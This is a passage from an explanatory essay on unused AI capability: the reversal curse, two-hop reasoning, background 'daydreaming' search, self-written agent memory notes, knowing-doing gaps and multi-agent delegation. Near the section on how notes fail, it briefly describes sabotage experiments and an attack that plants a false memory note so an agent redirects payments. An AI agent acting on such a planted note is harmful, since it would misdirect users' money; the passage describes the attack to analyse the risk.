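The same thing seems to happen with real people. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. They then gave it the parent from each of the 1,573 parent-child pairs it had produced and asked for the child. GPT-4 got 33% right, even with a pair counted as correct if any of ten attempts was. The usual comparison of 79% with 33% understates the difference, because GPT-4 had already named the parent in all of those pairs. Some of the failures may come from training that discourages answers about private individuals, but older models without such training showed a similar pattern.

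Models easily reverse a fact when the original statement is in the prompt, so the problem is in how training stores the fact. More text does not necessarily fix this. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that word frequencies are so uneven that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens. Its remedy is to train on reversed text as well. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the fine-tuning data raised a 1-billion-weight model's score on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. But a model that answers reversed questions correctly may still not have learned to infer the reverse fact from the original. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studies training methods that hide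 words anywhere in a sentence and make the model fill them in. Its measurements suggest that the model stores the forward and reverse facts as two separate entries.

All of these remedies change the weights, but extra reasoning recovers part of what is missing without changing them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared models' recall of stored facts with and without reasoning. For GPT-5, reasoning added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. Reasoning could help by allowing trial and error. For example, a model that can't get from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son could list famous actors, recall each one's mother and stop at Tom Cruise. However, it would do this search only after someone asked the question.

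### Joining two facts

A model that has learned who Russ married and where she was born has enough information to say where Russ's spouse was born. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 such chains of facts and fine-tuned four models on them, including GPT-4o. For 450 chains, the training data included the combined question, to teach the models to connect the facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The models recalled these facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them when allowed to reason in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

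One possible cause is the order of the layers. If the layer that stores Russ's marriage comes after the one that stores his wife's birthplace, the model retrieves her name too late to look up where she was born. But facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time, giving about 50% accuracy. Balesni and colleagues also forced one model to store the first facts in earlier layers than the second, and it still failed. They suggest instead that the model learns to represent Russ's wife, Hay, in a form suited to writing out her name, which may be the wrong form for looking up something else about her.

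*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of something similar in a small eight-layer model trained on artificial symbols. The lower layers identified the linking item correctly, but the upper layers could use it to look up a second fact only if that fact had appeared in combined questions during training. Otherwise, the upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output. When the researchers made the upper and lower halves share weights and ran the input through twice, the model could combine facts in all their test conditions.

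Exposure mattered just as much in ordinary English. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in texts that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. With the best of nine formats for these texts, a model correctly answered 76% of new two-step questions about those people. For people who had appeared only in plain biographies, accuracy did not exceed 2% with any format, although models could recall up to 97% of the single facts.

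Large models can still sometimes join facts without writing out their reasoning. Balesni and colleagues also taught Llama 3 8B invented facts that led to real ones, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and then asked who created that language. The model answered about 20% of such questions immediately. It knew more than 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, so it would have answered around 64% if it had always combined the facts it knew. Zhang and colleagues' result offers a possible explanation. Ordinary text refers to a well-known language in many indirect ways, so the model may have learned to look up facts about it from an indirect reference.

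Frontier models also do worse on real two-step questions when they can't reason in writing, though Balesni and colleagues' comparison suggests that the difference may shrink with scale. Some of the models' apparent success without written reasoning may be memory, since the answer to a combined question can appear in the training text. The weakness hardly matters when a user asks a question and lets the model think, but a model that never writes anything about Russ has no occasion to combine what it knows about him.

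### Patterns that training does combine

Models can draw some conclusions from training data without the relevant documents in context, an ability known as *out-of-context reasoning*. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models on examples that each gave a small clue to a hidden fact. In one of the five tasks, the examples listed distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and the model could afterwards say, without written reasoning, that the city was Paris. Fine-tuning sometimes worked where putting the examples in the prompt failed, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses related findings, including that models can describe behaviour they learned from examples.

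Repetition probably explains why models succeed at the Paris task but fail at the two-step ones. Every distance in the Paris task pushes the weights towards the same hidden answer, and the pushes add up over many examples. Two facts about different things, in separate documents, don't push the weights towards a shared answer. Training may therefore be good at finding what many documents have in common but poor at finding what follows from one particular pair.

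### Patel's puzzle

In *Questions about the Future of AI*, from around March 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that have memorised so much had, as far as he knew, made no new discoveries. He thought a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would notice when two facts together imply something new.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people aren't logically omniscient either. He had never noticed that a celebrity is someone people celebrate until he read about etymology. He thinks that nobody makes such a connection until they attend to both ideas at once, and that there are so many possible pairs that a machine has to go through them as slowly as people do.

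The experiments partly support Alexander. Models combine two facts much better when both are in the prompt, which is close to having both in attention. The Paris result is an exception, since no single prompt held all the clues. Patel accepted the point about omniscience but thought it left something unexplained, because people find connections between fields despite knowing far less, and Alexander has found many. If the only obstacle were the number of pairs, a system that knew more should still have found a few.

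In another reply, a writer named Eric Schmidt argued that well-read people have already made the easy discoveries. Patel found this implausible, because the number of possible connections between pairs of facts grows with the square of the number of facts. But the number of valuable connections could grow much more slowly.

AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, so Patel's factual premise is out of date. But people had already posed those problems, so the puzzle about unprompted connections remains.

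### The size of the search

A collection of $N$ facts contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. One million facts make about $5\times10^{11}$ pairs. If a model spends 1,000 tokens thinking about each pair, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the costs are:

| Search over one million facts | Combinations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact with 100 selected partners | 100 million | $100,000 |
| Every pair | 500 billion | $500 million |
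| Every group of three | 170 quadrillion | $170 trillion |

A large company could afford the $500 million it would cost to check every pair in a collection of a million facts, but that is a small collection. English Wikipedia has about seven million articles, and taking one fact from each would raise the cost to about $25 billion.

Reading the results would be harder still. Suppose one pair in a million yields something valuable, and an automatic critic accepts all of those and 1% of the rest. It would accept about five billion pairs, of which one in 10,000 would be valuable. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 9,500 years. Good selection reduces the number of pairs to think about and raises the share worth reading.

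The information scientist Don Swanson showed in 1986 how selection might work. In Raynaud's syndrome, blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. One group of medical papers linked the condition to thick blood and to platelets that clump together. Another group reported that fish oil reduced both. The two groups rarely cited each other. Swanson, who was not a physician, read both and proposed that fish oil might help. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients. Swanson called such cases *undiscovered public knowledge*.

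His inference has the same form as the question about Russ's spouse, with blood thickness as the link. It also suggests choosing pairs of subjects that share an intermediate term but have no papers in common. This takes far less work than trying every pair, though it can't find connections that nobody has described in shared terms.

### Daydreaming

Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, proposes a way for models to search without a question. The pseudonymous essayist was responding to Patel, and he points out that human researchers keep thinking between tasks while a language model runs only when something calls it. His loop would run in the background:

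1. A program picks two items at random from a store of facts.
2. A model looks for a connection that isn't obvious, such as an analogy or a testable hypothesis.
3. A critic, which may be the same model with a different prompt, scores the idea for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best ideas to the store, where they can be picked again.

The last step lets the loop reach larger combinations. If facts A and B produce a good idea, the loop can later combine that idea with C, without searching every group of three. It will miss facts that are interesting only when all three are combined, but Gwern thinks such cases may be too rare to worry about.

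He estimates the extra cost at up to 20 times that of ordinary use, based on a rough comparison with the human brain, and calls it a "daydreaming tax". Most users wouldn't pay it for an occasional insight. He suggests that developers might pay it and then train cheaper models on the results. That training would change the weights, so it would go beyond closing an overhang.

The essay contains no experiment, and the critic looks like the weak point. Gwern warns that some of the billions of ideas could score well by exploiting the critic's mistakes, then enter the store and produce more. Plausible errors are easy to find. One of Alexander's own examples was that "dream" and "trauma" share a root, but the standard etymologies trace "dream" to a Germanic word and "trauma" to the Greek word for "wound".

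Restricting the search to related facts would save most of the money, but Gwern suspects that the most distant pairs may be the important ones. Swanson's example gives some reason to doubt this, because his two subjects were far apart in the literature but still had an obvious link. *Latent learning* (2025) points to a similar need for selection. A system with access to its past training examples generalised better on tasks related to the reversal curse, but its ideal retrieval mechanism always supplied the relevant examples.

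### Working ahead of the question

*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tests a more limited idea. A model often has a document or a body of code long before anyone asks about it. In the idle time, the model reads this context $c$ and writes a new version $c'$ that includes conclusions it predicts will be useful. When a question $q$ arrives, the model answers from $q$ and $c'$ with a smaller compute budget.

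One of their test problems describes a game in which two players take turns removing one or four counters from a stack, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Before seeing the question, a model could work out that the second player can force a win when the stack size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 5. When it is later asked how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let the second player force a win, it only has to count them to get 809.

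Lin and colleagues split existing maths problems into a context and a question in this way. Preparation let models reach the same accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens at question time, though OpenAI's o1 gained little. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on school-level problems and 18% on competition problems. When ten questions shared a context, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower. This assumes that tokens cost ten times as much while a user is waiting; otherwise the saving would be smaller or might disappear.

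With a large token budget at question time, ordinary reasoning did slightly better on the school-level problems, possibly because the prepared notes contained distractions. Five sets of notes generally beat ten. On a software task that asked which files a change would affect, preparation saved up to about a third of the tokens at small budgets but again lost its advantage at large ones.

Lin and colleagues found that sleep-time compute helped most when the question was easy to predict from the context. It is therefore best suited to conclusions that someone was likely to ask for anyway. Gwern's loop is for questions that nobody would think of, and these results give little reason to expect the same efficiency there.

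### What models have found in the literature

In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the answers. This helped mathematicians who had missed those papers, but other people had drawn the conclusions long before.

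A case from early 2025 is closer to Swanson's. Researchers at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system of cooperating Gemini models, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The system had received the group's 2023 paper, which said that these pieces of DNA use viral tails. It extended this by proposing that they take tails from many different viruses, which the group had already found in experiments but not yet published. José Penadés, one of the group's leaders, said that the parts of the answer had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

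The open Erdős problems that AI systems have since solved are stronger evidence of new inference, at least where a literature search finds no earlier solution. The search is needed because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new.

In each of these cases, people chose the question, and by doing so they did most of the selecting. A test of unprompted discovery would give a model a large collection of papers and no question, then count how many of its proposed connections held up and how many failed. The papers would have to be newer than the model's training data, or come from a field where nobody had yet made the connections. Otherwise the model could be repeating a known result. A model that proposes fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome today, for example, probably learned the idea from text about Swanson's work.

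## Information within reach but not used

The data gap covers documents, databases, experiment logs and records of a system's own earlier attempts. The system may never open a file, may read it but keep nothing for the next session, or may save a note and then fail to find it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a stored record as part of self-improvement only if later work uses it.

### Learning from the context

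A model with fixed weights can still get better at a task when its context contains instructions, facts or worked examples. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The improvement disappears when the context is cleared, unless other software has saved something from it.

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, made a good early test of whether a model can learn a language from its context, because the web contains almost nothing written in it. In 2024, Google put a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences into the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. In later experiments with other models, Seth Aycock and colleagues traced most of the benefit to the example sentences and little to the explanations of grammar, which shows that a model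 can have a whole book in its context and use only part of it.

Also in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested *many-shot prompting*, which fills the context with hundreds or thousands of worked examples instead of a handful, and found large gains on many tasks. But the gains can be small. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave DeepSeek-V3.1 as many training examples as its context could hold. Its average score on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, rose only from 42.4% to 46.0%, and its average on two financial tests rose from 69.1% to 69.6%. When the model instead worked through the training tasks and wrote notes on them, it scored 59.4% on AppWorld and 81.9% on the financial tests. Writing the notes took extra inference, so not all of that difference comes from better use of the same data.

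### How a system writes notes for itself

The simplest of these note-writing systems comes from Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th problem, $M_i$ the notes so far and $\tilde y_i$ the model's answer, then

$$\tilde y_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde y_i).$$

Gen is the model answering the problem with the notes in its context. Cur, the curator, is the same model with a different prompt, and it rewrites the notes after each answer. It has no access to the correct answers, so the model has to evaluate its own answers. A second version also looks up the three most similar earlier problems by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers computed from texts so that similar texts get similar lists.

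The largest gain was on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote a program that tried every combination, and the system saved it in the cheatsheet for the remaining puzzles. GPT-4o scored 99%, compared with 19% when it had the same instructions but an empty cheatsheet. It could already write the program, so the gain came as much from unused action as from unused data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and scored 14%.

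On the 2024 AIME competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 23.3% with a plain prompt and 50.0% with notes. It scored 36.7% with the new instructions but no notes, so about half of the improvement did not come from the notes. The notes also raised average token use from 494 to 1,831 per question. Extra computation does not seem to explain the rest of the improvement, because a majority vote among three answers without notes scored 33.3% using roughly 1,500 tokens. However, the difference between 36.7% and 50.0% is only four questions out of 30.

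In Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), the same model plays three roles. It attempts the task, draws lessons from the attempt and writes them up as short entries. Ordinary code merges new entries into a list, which also tracks how often each entry proved helpful or harmful. The model may be given the correct answers to its training tasks or only evidence from its attempts, such as whether its code ran. The entries more than doubled the number of input tokens per AppWorld task, although reusing earlier processing can make most of those tokens cheaper.

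*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores each lesson as a title, a one-sentence description and a short piece of advice. A model that can't see the correct answer judges whether each attempt succeeded, and the system draws lessons from both failures and successes. For the next task, the system uses an embedding search to find the most similar past experiences and adds their lessons to the prompt.

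| System | Model and test | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| ACE, no correct answers given | DeepSeek-V3.1, AppWorld | 42.4% | 57.2% |
| ACE, no correct answers given | GPT-5.1, easier part of AppWorld | 54.2% | 61.3% |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, websites (WebArena) | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.0% | 57.4% |

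### A right rule and a wrong one

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for October's sales. The shop had 57 orders, but its website lists only 20 per page. The agent adds up only the first page, and the accounting software rejects the total. The agent finds the cause and saves a rule: "Order lists show 20 rows per page. Open every page before adding up." In November, the owner asks for total refunds. A search of the agent's saved rules finds this one because the two requests are similar, so the agent opens every page and gets the right answer, even though its weights haven't changed.

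A wrong rule can spread in the same way. Suppose the agent also saved the rule "Sales are the sum of all the rows," which gave the right total for October because no customer cancelled an order that month. In December, five customers cancel. The agent retrieves the rule, counts the cancelled orders and reports a total that is too high. If the judge is the same model and has read the same rule, it may accept the total, and the agent then saves a second note that agrees with the first.

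*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which a correct result hides faulty reasoning and later tasks keep retrieving the faulty lesson. The system therefore examines attempts that succeeded for the wrong reasons as well as failed attempts. It compares several attempts at the same task, writes down what separated the good ones from the bad, and states when the lesson applies. It then checks the new lesson against related notes and merges or replaces them.

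Misjudged attempts are probably common. On one part of WebArena, ReasoningBank's judge was right 72.7% of the time. If the agent succeeds on 40% of tasks and the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, about 36% of the "successes" the agent learns from are really failures. Yet when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate hardly changed. Perhaps failed attempts still contain useful advice, or perhaps the content of the notes matters less than it seems.

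### Newer tests of the same idea

Some evidence supports that second possibility. Song and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhao and others, which included ReasoningBank and found that success did not consistently fall when an agent's condensed lessons were replaced with meaningless symbols. A fair test of notes may therefore need to compare them with a placebo, meaning text of similar length with no useful content, as well as with an empty memory.

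ReasoningBank also improved results much less when another group tested it. In the original tests on WebArena, three models gained 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points. Song and colleagues used four newer models, which gained only 0.2 to 1.5 points, even though ReasoningBank was given the official outcomes and reference answers while it built its memory. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, gained the least, going from 64.2% to 64.4%. But weaker models also gained little, so the newer models' greater ability probably doesn't fully explain the smaller gains.

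Their own system, Hippo, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 72.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, Hippo raised the model's score from 81.5% to 88.5%, while ReasoningBank raised it to 82.5%. If these results hold up, notes can still help a strong model. But ReasoningBank's results also looked good when its own developers reported them, so an independent test of Hippo would be stronger evidence than another benchmark result from the same team.

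Other successors focus on how to write and select notes. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), an agent also revises its procedure for writing notes, and it reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) examines whether choosing memories carefully works better than collecting more of them. It counts the tokens spent on both building and using the memory, which is the right way to measure an overhang with a stated budget.

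### How notes fail

More context can make a model perform worse. When Suzgun and colleagues left every earlier question and answer in the context unedited, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.7% on AIME 2024, 10 points below its score with an empty cheatsheet. Accumulating edited notes can also hurt performance. In the Hippo experiments, a system that kept adding lessons without merging them improved at first, then declined until it did worse than a system with no memory.

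Shortening the notes can also hurt performance. In one AppWorld run, Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent was scoring 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote them as a 122-token summary, and the score dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it got without notes. Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. ACE avoids it by changing individual entries instead of rewriting all the notes. Much of its benefit comes from this. On the easier part of AppWorld, ACE gained 17.0 points with such updates but only 3.6 when the model rewrote everything each time.

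The system also has to retrieve a good note when it is relevant. When Hippo's memory contained a lesson that matched the task, its search selected that lesson 75.2% of the time. Irrelevant notes can also do harm. Pasting similar past answers into the prompt lowered GPT-4o's score on graduate-level science questions from 57.1% to 55.1%, a difference of about four questions.

False notes do the most damage when nothing contradicts them. In one of the financial tests, the model labels items in company reports, and nothing in the task shows whether a label is right. When ACE updated its notes on this test without the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues also tested how much sabotage the system could tolerate by having a model insert harmful lessons during training. With one insertion every five steps, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% without sabotage.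 It fell below the score without notes, to 66.7%, only when they sabotaged every step.

That experiment measured average accuracy, which an attacker may not care about. Someone who wants an agent to send payments to the wrong account needs only one planted note that the agent retrieves when it makes a payment, and the agent's average score could stay the same.

Lessons may also fail to carry over to new situations. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) tested nine methods on simulated trading tasks, with the model's weights fixed. Seven did better than a system without memory on new tasks that resembled the practice ones. When the researchers changed how the market information appeared or which opponents were trading, only three of those seven kept any advantage. No method reliably revised an old rule after the market started to follow a different one. One method, which wrote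 reflections on its experience, fell further behind the system without memory as evidence against the old rule accumulated.

*SEAGym* (2026) found a subtler problem with ACE on programming tasks. The notes encouraged the agent's good habit of checking that its program worked, but in one case they left out a requirement about the final state of the files, which the official test would also check.

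Better selection might help with several of these problems. Lin and colleagues found that agents often wrote candidate notes that would have improved their results substantially, but then chose worse ones. As with repeated attempts at a maths problem, the agents lacked a good enough verifier.

### Notes compared with learning in the weights

Critics see notes as a poor substitute for continual learning, in which experience changes the model itself. In a 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel compared relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one failed attempt and giving the next student written advice. A note contains only what the model can put into words, and the model has to process it again each time it uses the note. Training can also combine weak evidence from many examples, as when models trained on distances to an unnamed city inferred that it was Paris.

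Weak models also benefit less from notes. GPT-4o-mini scored 16.7% on AIME 2024 with a plain prompt and 13.3% with one version of Dynamic Cheatsheet. It produced too few good solutions to save and had trouble using the ones it had. Notes written by a stronger model gave mixed results. A model that cannot follow a solution is unlikely to get much from notes about it, so training may be the only remedy.

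But learning in the weights also has problems. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot infer that B is A, though it can do so easily when the fact is in its context. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, describes fine-tuning as a very inefficient way to learn from a small specialised collection of documents, and proposes first using the collection to generate a larger and more varied body of text. Training on new tasks can also damage old abilities. Notes seem to do this less often. In the trading experiments, only one of the nine methods lost more of an earlier skill, on average, than the system without memory did. People can also read the notes and delete bad ones.

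The few direct comparisons between notes and fine-tuning do not clearly favor either. Lin and colleagues report that the best notes in their trading tests produced gains similar to fine-tuning's. Which method works better may depend on what the system has to learn. A rule about page lengths fits in one sentence, but judgment about which experiments are worth running may not.

Some systems use both methods. *ENGRAM* (2026) lists several, including EDGE, which discards stored experience that proves unhelpful and also trains the model.

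### Information that other people hold

Developers can measure how much a model gains from a document only by giving the model the document, so they can't measure the gain from information they aren't allowed to see, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. This gain is part of what Goemans and colleagues call asset gain. It depends on the model as well as the data. A model that can't turn a known flaw into a working attack would gain little from the list, while a slightly better model might gain a great deal. Neither the developer's ordinary tests nor the owner's knowledge of the data is enough to predict the gain.

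A developer could run a partial test with information that was secret until recently, such as flaws that became public after the model's training ended. This would show how well the model uses that kind of information, but not how valuable the remaining secrets are. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national security authorities, but add that the results would be hard to generalise because restricted assets differ so much. To indicate how large the gains could be, they cite a 2023 study by Tom Davidson and others, which found that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. The study dealt with data used for fine-tuning, so the figure is weak evidence of what a model could do with the same data in its context.

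Other useful information is out of reach because nobody has written it down. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a dispute over how much this matters for AI research. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that too much of the necessary skill is in researchers' heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, collecting enough recordings to begin would take months, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Davidson expects better learning algorithms to need far less data, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

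Both could be right about different kinds of information. A more efficient learner would need fewer recordings of engineers at work, but it still could not learn from an experiment's results until it or a person had run the experiment.

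## Actions and plans not tried

The action gap covers experiments a system could run but doesn't, along with other untried actions. For example, a system may do long arithmetic step by step when it could run a program, or read fifty reports one after another when it could give each to a copy of itself.

### The agent loop

An *agent* is a model that a scaffold runs again and again, so that its outputs have effects and the model can react to them. Each round goes roughly like this:

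1. The scaffold puts the goal, the permitted actions and a record of earlier steps into the context.
2. The model writes some reasoning, which may include a plan.
3. The model names an action, such as a web search or a command, in a format the scaffold recognises.
4. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the record, which the model reads in the next round.

A useful action can drop out of this loop because the scaffold doesn't offer it, because the model doesn't think of it, or because the model identifies it and does something else. The chance that the agent uses it is therefore

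$$P(\text{offered})\times P(\text{considered}\mid\text{offered})\times P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{considered}).$$

Suppose a scaffold always offers a calculator. On steps where the calculator would help, the model considers using it half the time and, when it does, chooses it 60% of the time. The agent then uses the calculator on 30% of those steps. Reminding the model about the calculator could at most double that.

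Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes search agents that tended to start with long, specific queries, which returned few results. The agents could already start with short queries but usually didn't until engineers added advice to the prompt.

### Knowing what to do and not doing it

A model has a *knowing-doing gap* when it identifies the right action but takes a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues measured this gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) using a multi-armed bandit, a simple game in which the player has several buttons and 50 presses. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. The best button found so far gives a reasonable reward, but an untried button might give more.

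A standard algorithm for this game, called upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button the score

$$\bar r+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the button's average reward so far, $n$ is how often the player has pressed it and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. It is infinite for an untried button, so the algorithm tries every button once before it starts to compare them.

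In 64 games, Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and press the button with the highest one. The model's reasoning pointed to the right button 87% of the time. But when the reasoning was right, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made the *greedy* choice, the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. The paper's figures are not quite consistent, though the pattern is the same in every version. The introduction gives 64% for greedy choices, and the 58% and 21% may be shares of all steps, which would make them 67% and 24% of the steps with correct reasoning.

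In one printed response, the model wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores and were therefore "highly prioritized for exploration", but it then pressed a button it had already pressed seven times.

Once every button has been tried, the best-scoring tried button is the best-scoring button overall, so the greedy choice can differ from the right one only while some button is untried. Most of this gap therefore came from failing to try new buttons. In a related experiment with ten buttons, Schmied and colleagues changed the scaffold so that the agent pressed every button once at the start. With this small change and no additional training, Gemma2 27B did almost as well as the algorithm.

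The original study tested no frontier models, and follow-up studies from 2026 had mixed results. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test with three buttons on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model acted on its correct reasoning 41.6% of the time, and 50.3% after further training. However, its reasoning was correct on only 13.7% of steps before that training and 16.5% after, so this model's main problem was knowing what to do.

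More reasoning may close much of the gap between recognising that a tool is needed and calling it, at least in larger models. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gave models tasks that all required an outside tool, and compared how often each model recognised the need with how often it called the tool. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B recognised the need more often than it called the tool, by 42.58 percentage points. For the version that reasons before answering, the difference was 1.96 points. These differences could understate the errors, because cases where a model called the tool without recognising the need offset cases where it recognised the need but did not call the tool. The two versions may also differ in their training, in which case the comparison does not hold the weights fixed.

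The gap also appears in games against opponents. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models earned less than they would have by playing the best response to their own beliefs about the game. This was true both for beliefs the researchers extracted from the models' internal activity and for beliefs the models stated.

Acting more readily is not always an improvement. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on decisions about cancer treatment and found gaps of 3.1% to 9.1%. When guidelines allowed several treatments, a model would often list a correct one and then ask for more information instead of recommending it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but only because it committed to a treatment more readily, often the wrong one. If a wrong treatment does far more harm than a delay, asking for more information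 may be better.

Long tasks make the measurement harder, because an agent that runs a shop badly for months may have misread the market, or read it correctly and failed to act. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that comparing the agent with an ideal player who knows everything doesn't separate these two failures, so it compares the agent with a statistical program that sees the same information.

### Tools and experiments

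Models have a related problem with procedures they know but can't carry out reliably. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write a correct program for a problem but make mistakes when they follow its steps themselves. The remedy is one extra tool that lets the model run the program. Running it also takes less computation than having the model work through the steps.

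Tools can also give a model facts it could not work out by reasoning alone. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, which shows what a program does as it runs. Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first language-model agent to find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers.

An example with invented numbers shows when an experiment is worth more than further thought. An online shop has become slow, and an agent has time for one repair, which is worth $1,000 if it works. From its records, the agent estimates a 60% chance that the database is at fault and a 40% chance that the network is. It could think for longer, but the records fit both causes almost equally well. Or it could run a test that identifies the true cause 95% of the time, whichever it is.

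| What the agent does first | Cost | Chance of choosing the right repair | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 60% | $600 |
| Thinks for longer | $10 | 65% | $640 |
| Runs the test | $20 | 95% | $930 |

In general, the value of an experiment before its cost is

$$\sum_r P(r)\max_a E[U\mid a,r]-\max_a E[U\mid a],$$

where $r$ is a possible result, $a$ is a possible action and $U$ is the payoff. Here it comes to $950 − $600 = $350. The formula also shows when an experiment is worthless. If the agent were already 97% sure that the database was at fault, a test result blaming the network would only lower this to 63%. The agent would repair the database whatever the test showed, so the $20 would be wasted.

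The result of an experiment can also help later agents. Anthropic built an agent that tried a badly described tool dozens of times, found where it went wrong and rewrote the description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

### Delegating to copies

A scaffold can also let a model start copies of itself or of another model and give them work. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent plans the search and saves the plan outside its context in case the context overflows. It then starts several subagents, which search at the same time and report back, and decides whether to start more. Each subagent has its own context, so together they can read far more than one agent could.

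With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched one after another and failed, while the team divided up the companies and succeeded.

Much of the gain may come from extra computation. Anthropic says a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team of agents about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't show how much delegation would help if the team and the single agent used the same number of tokens.

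Delegation also goes wrong. Early versions of the system started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent told three subagents to research the semiconductor shortage, with no further instructions, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while the other two both investigated supply chains in 2025. The engineers had to add rules to the prompt about how many agents to use for a question and how to describe a task. They also warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on separately than research does.

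A year later, a very large coding project had many such pieces. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and Claude Code depends on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun from Zig into Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The Zig code had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the translation passed Bun's whole test suite after 11 days. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

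For most of the work, one copy wrote code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning. Once the files were translated, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the scaffold divided among the copies. The copies then worked through the failing tests, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

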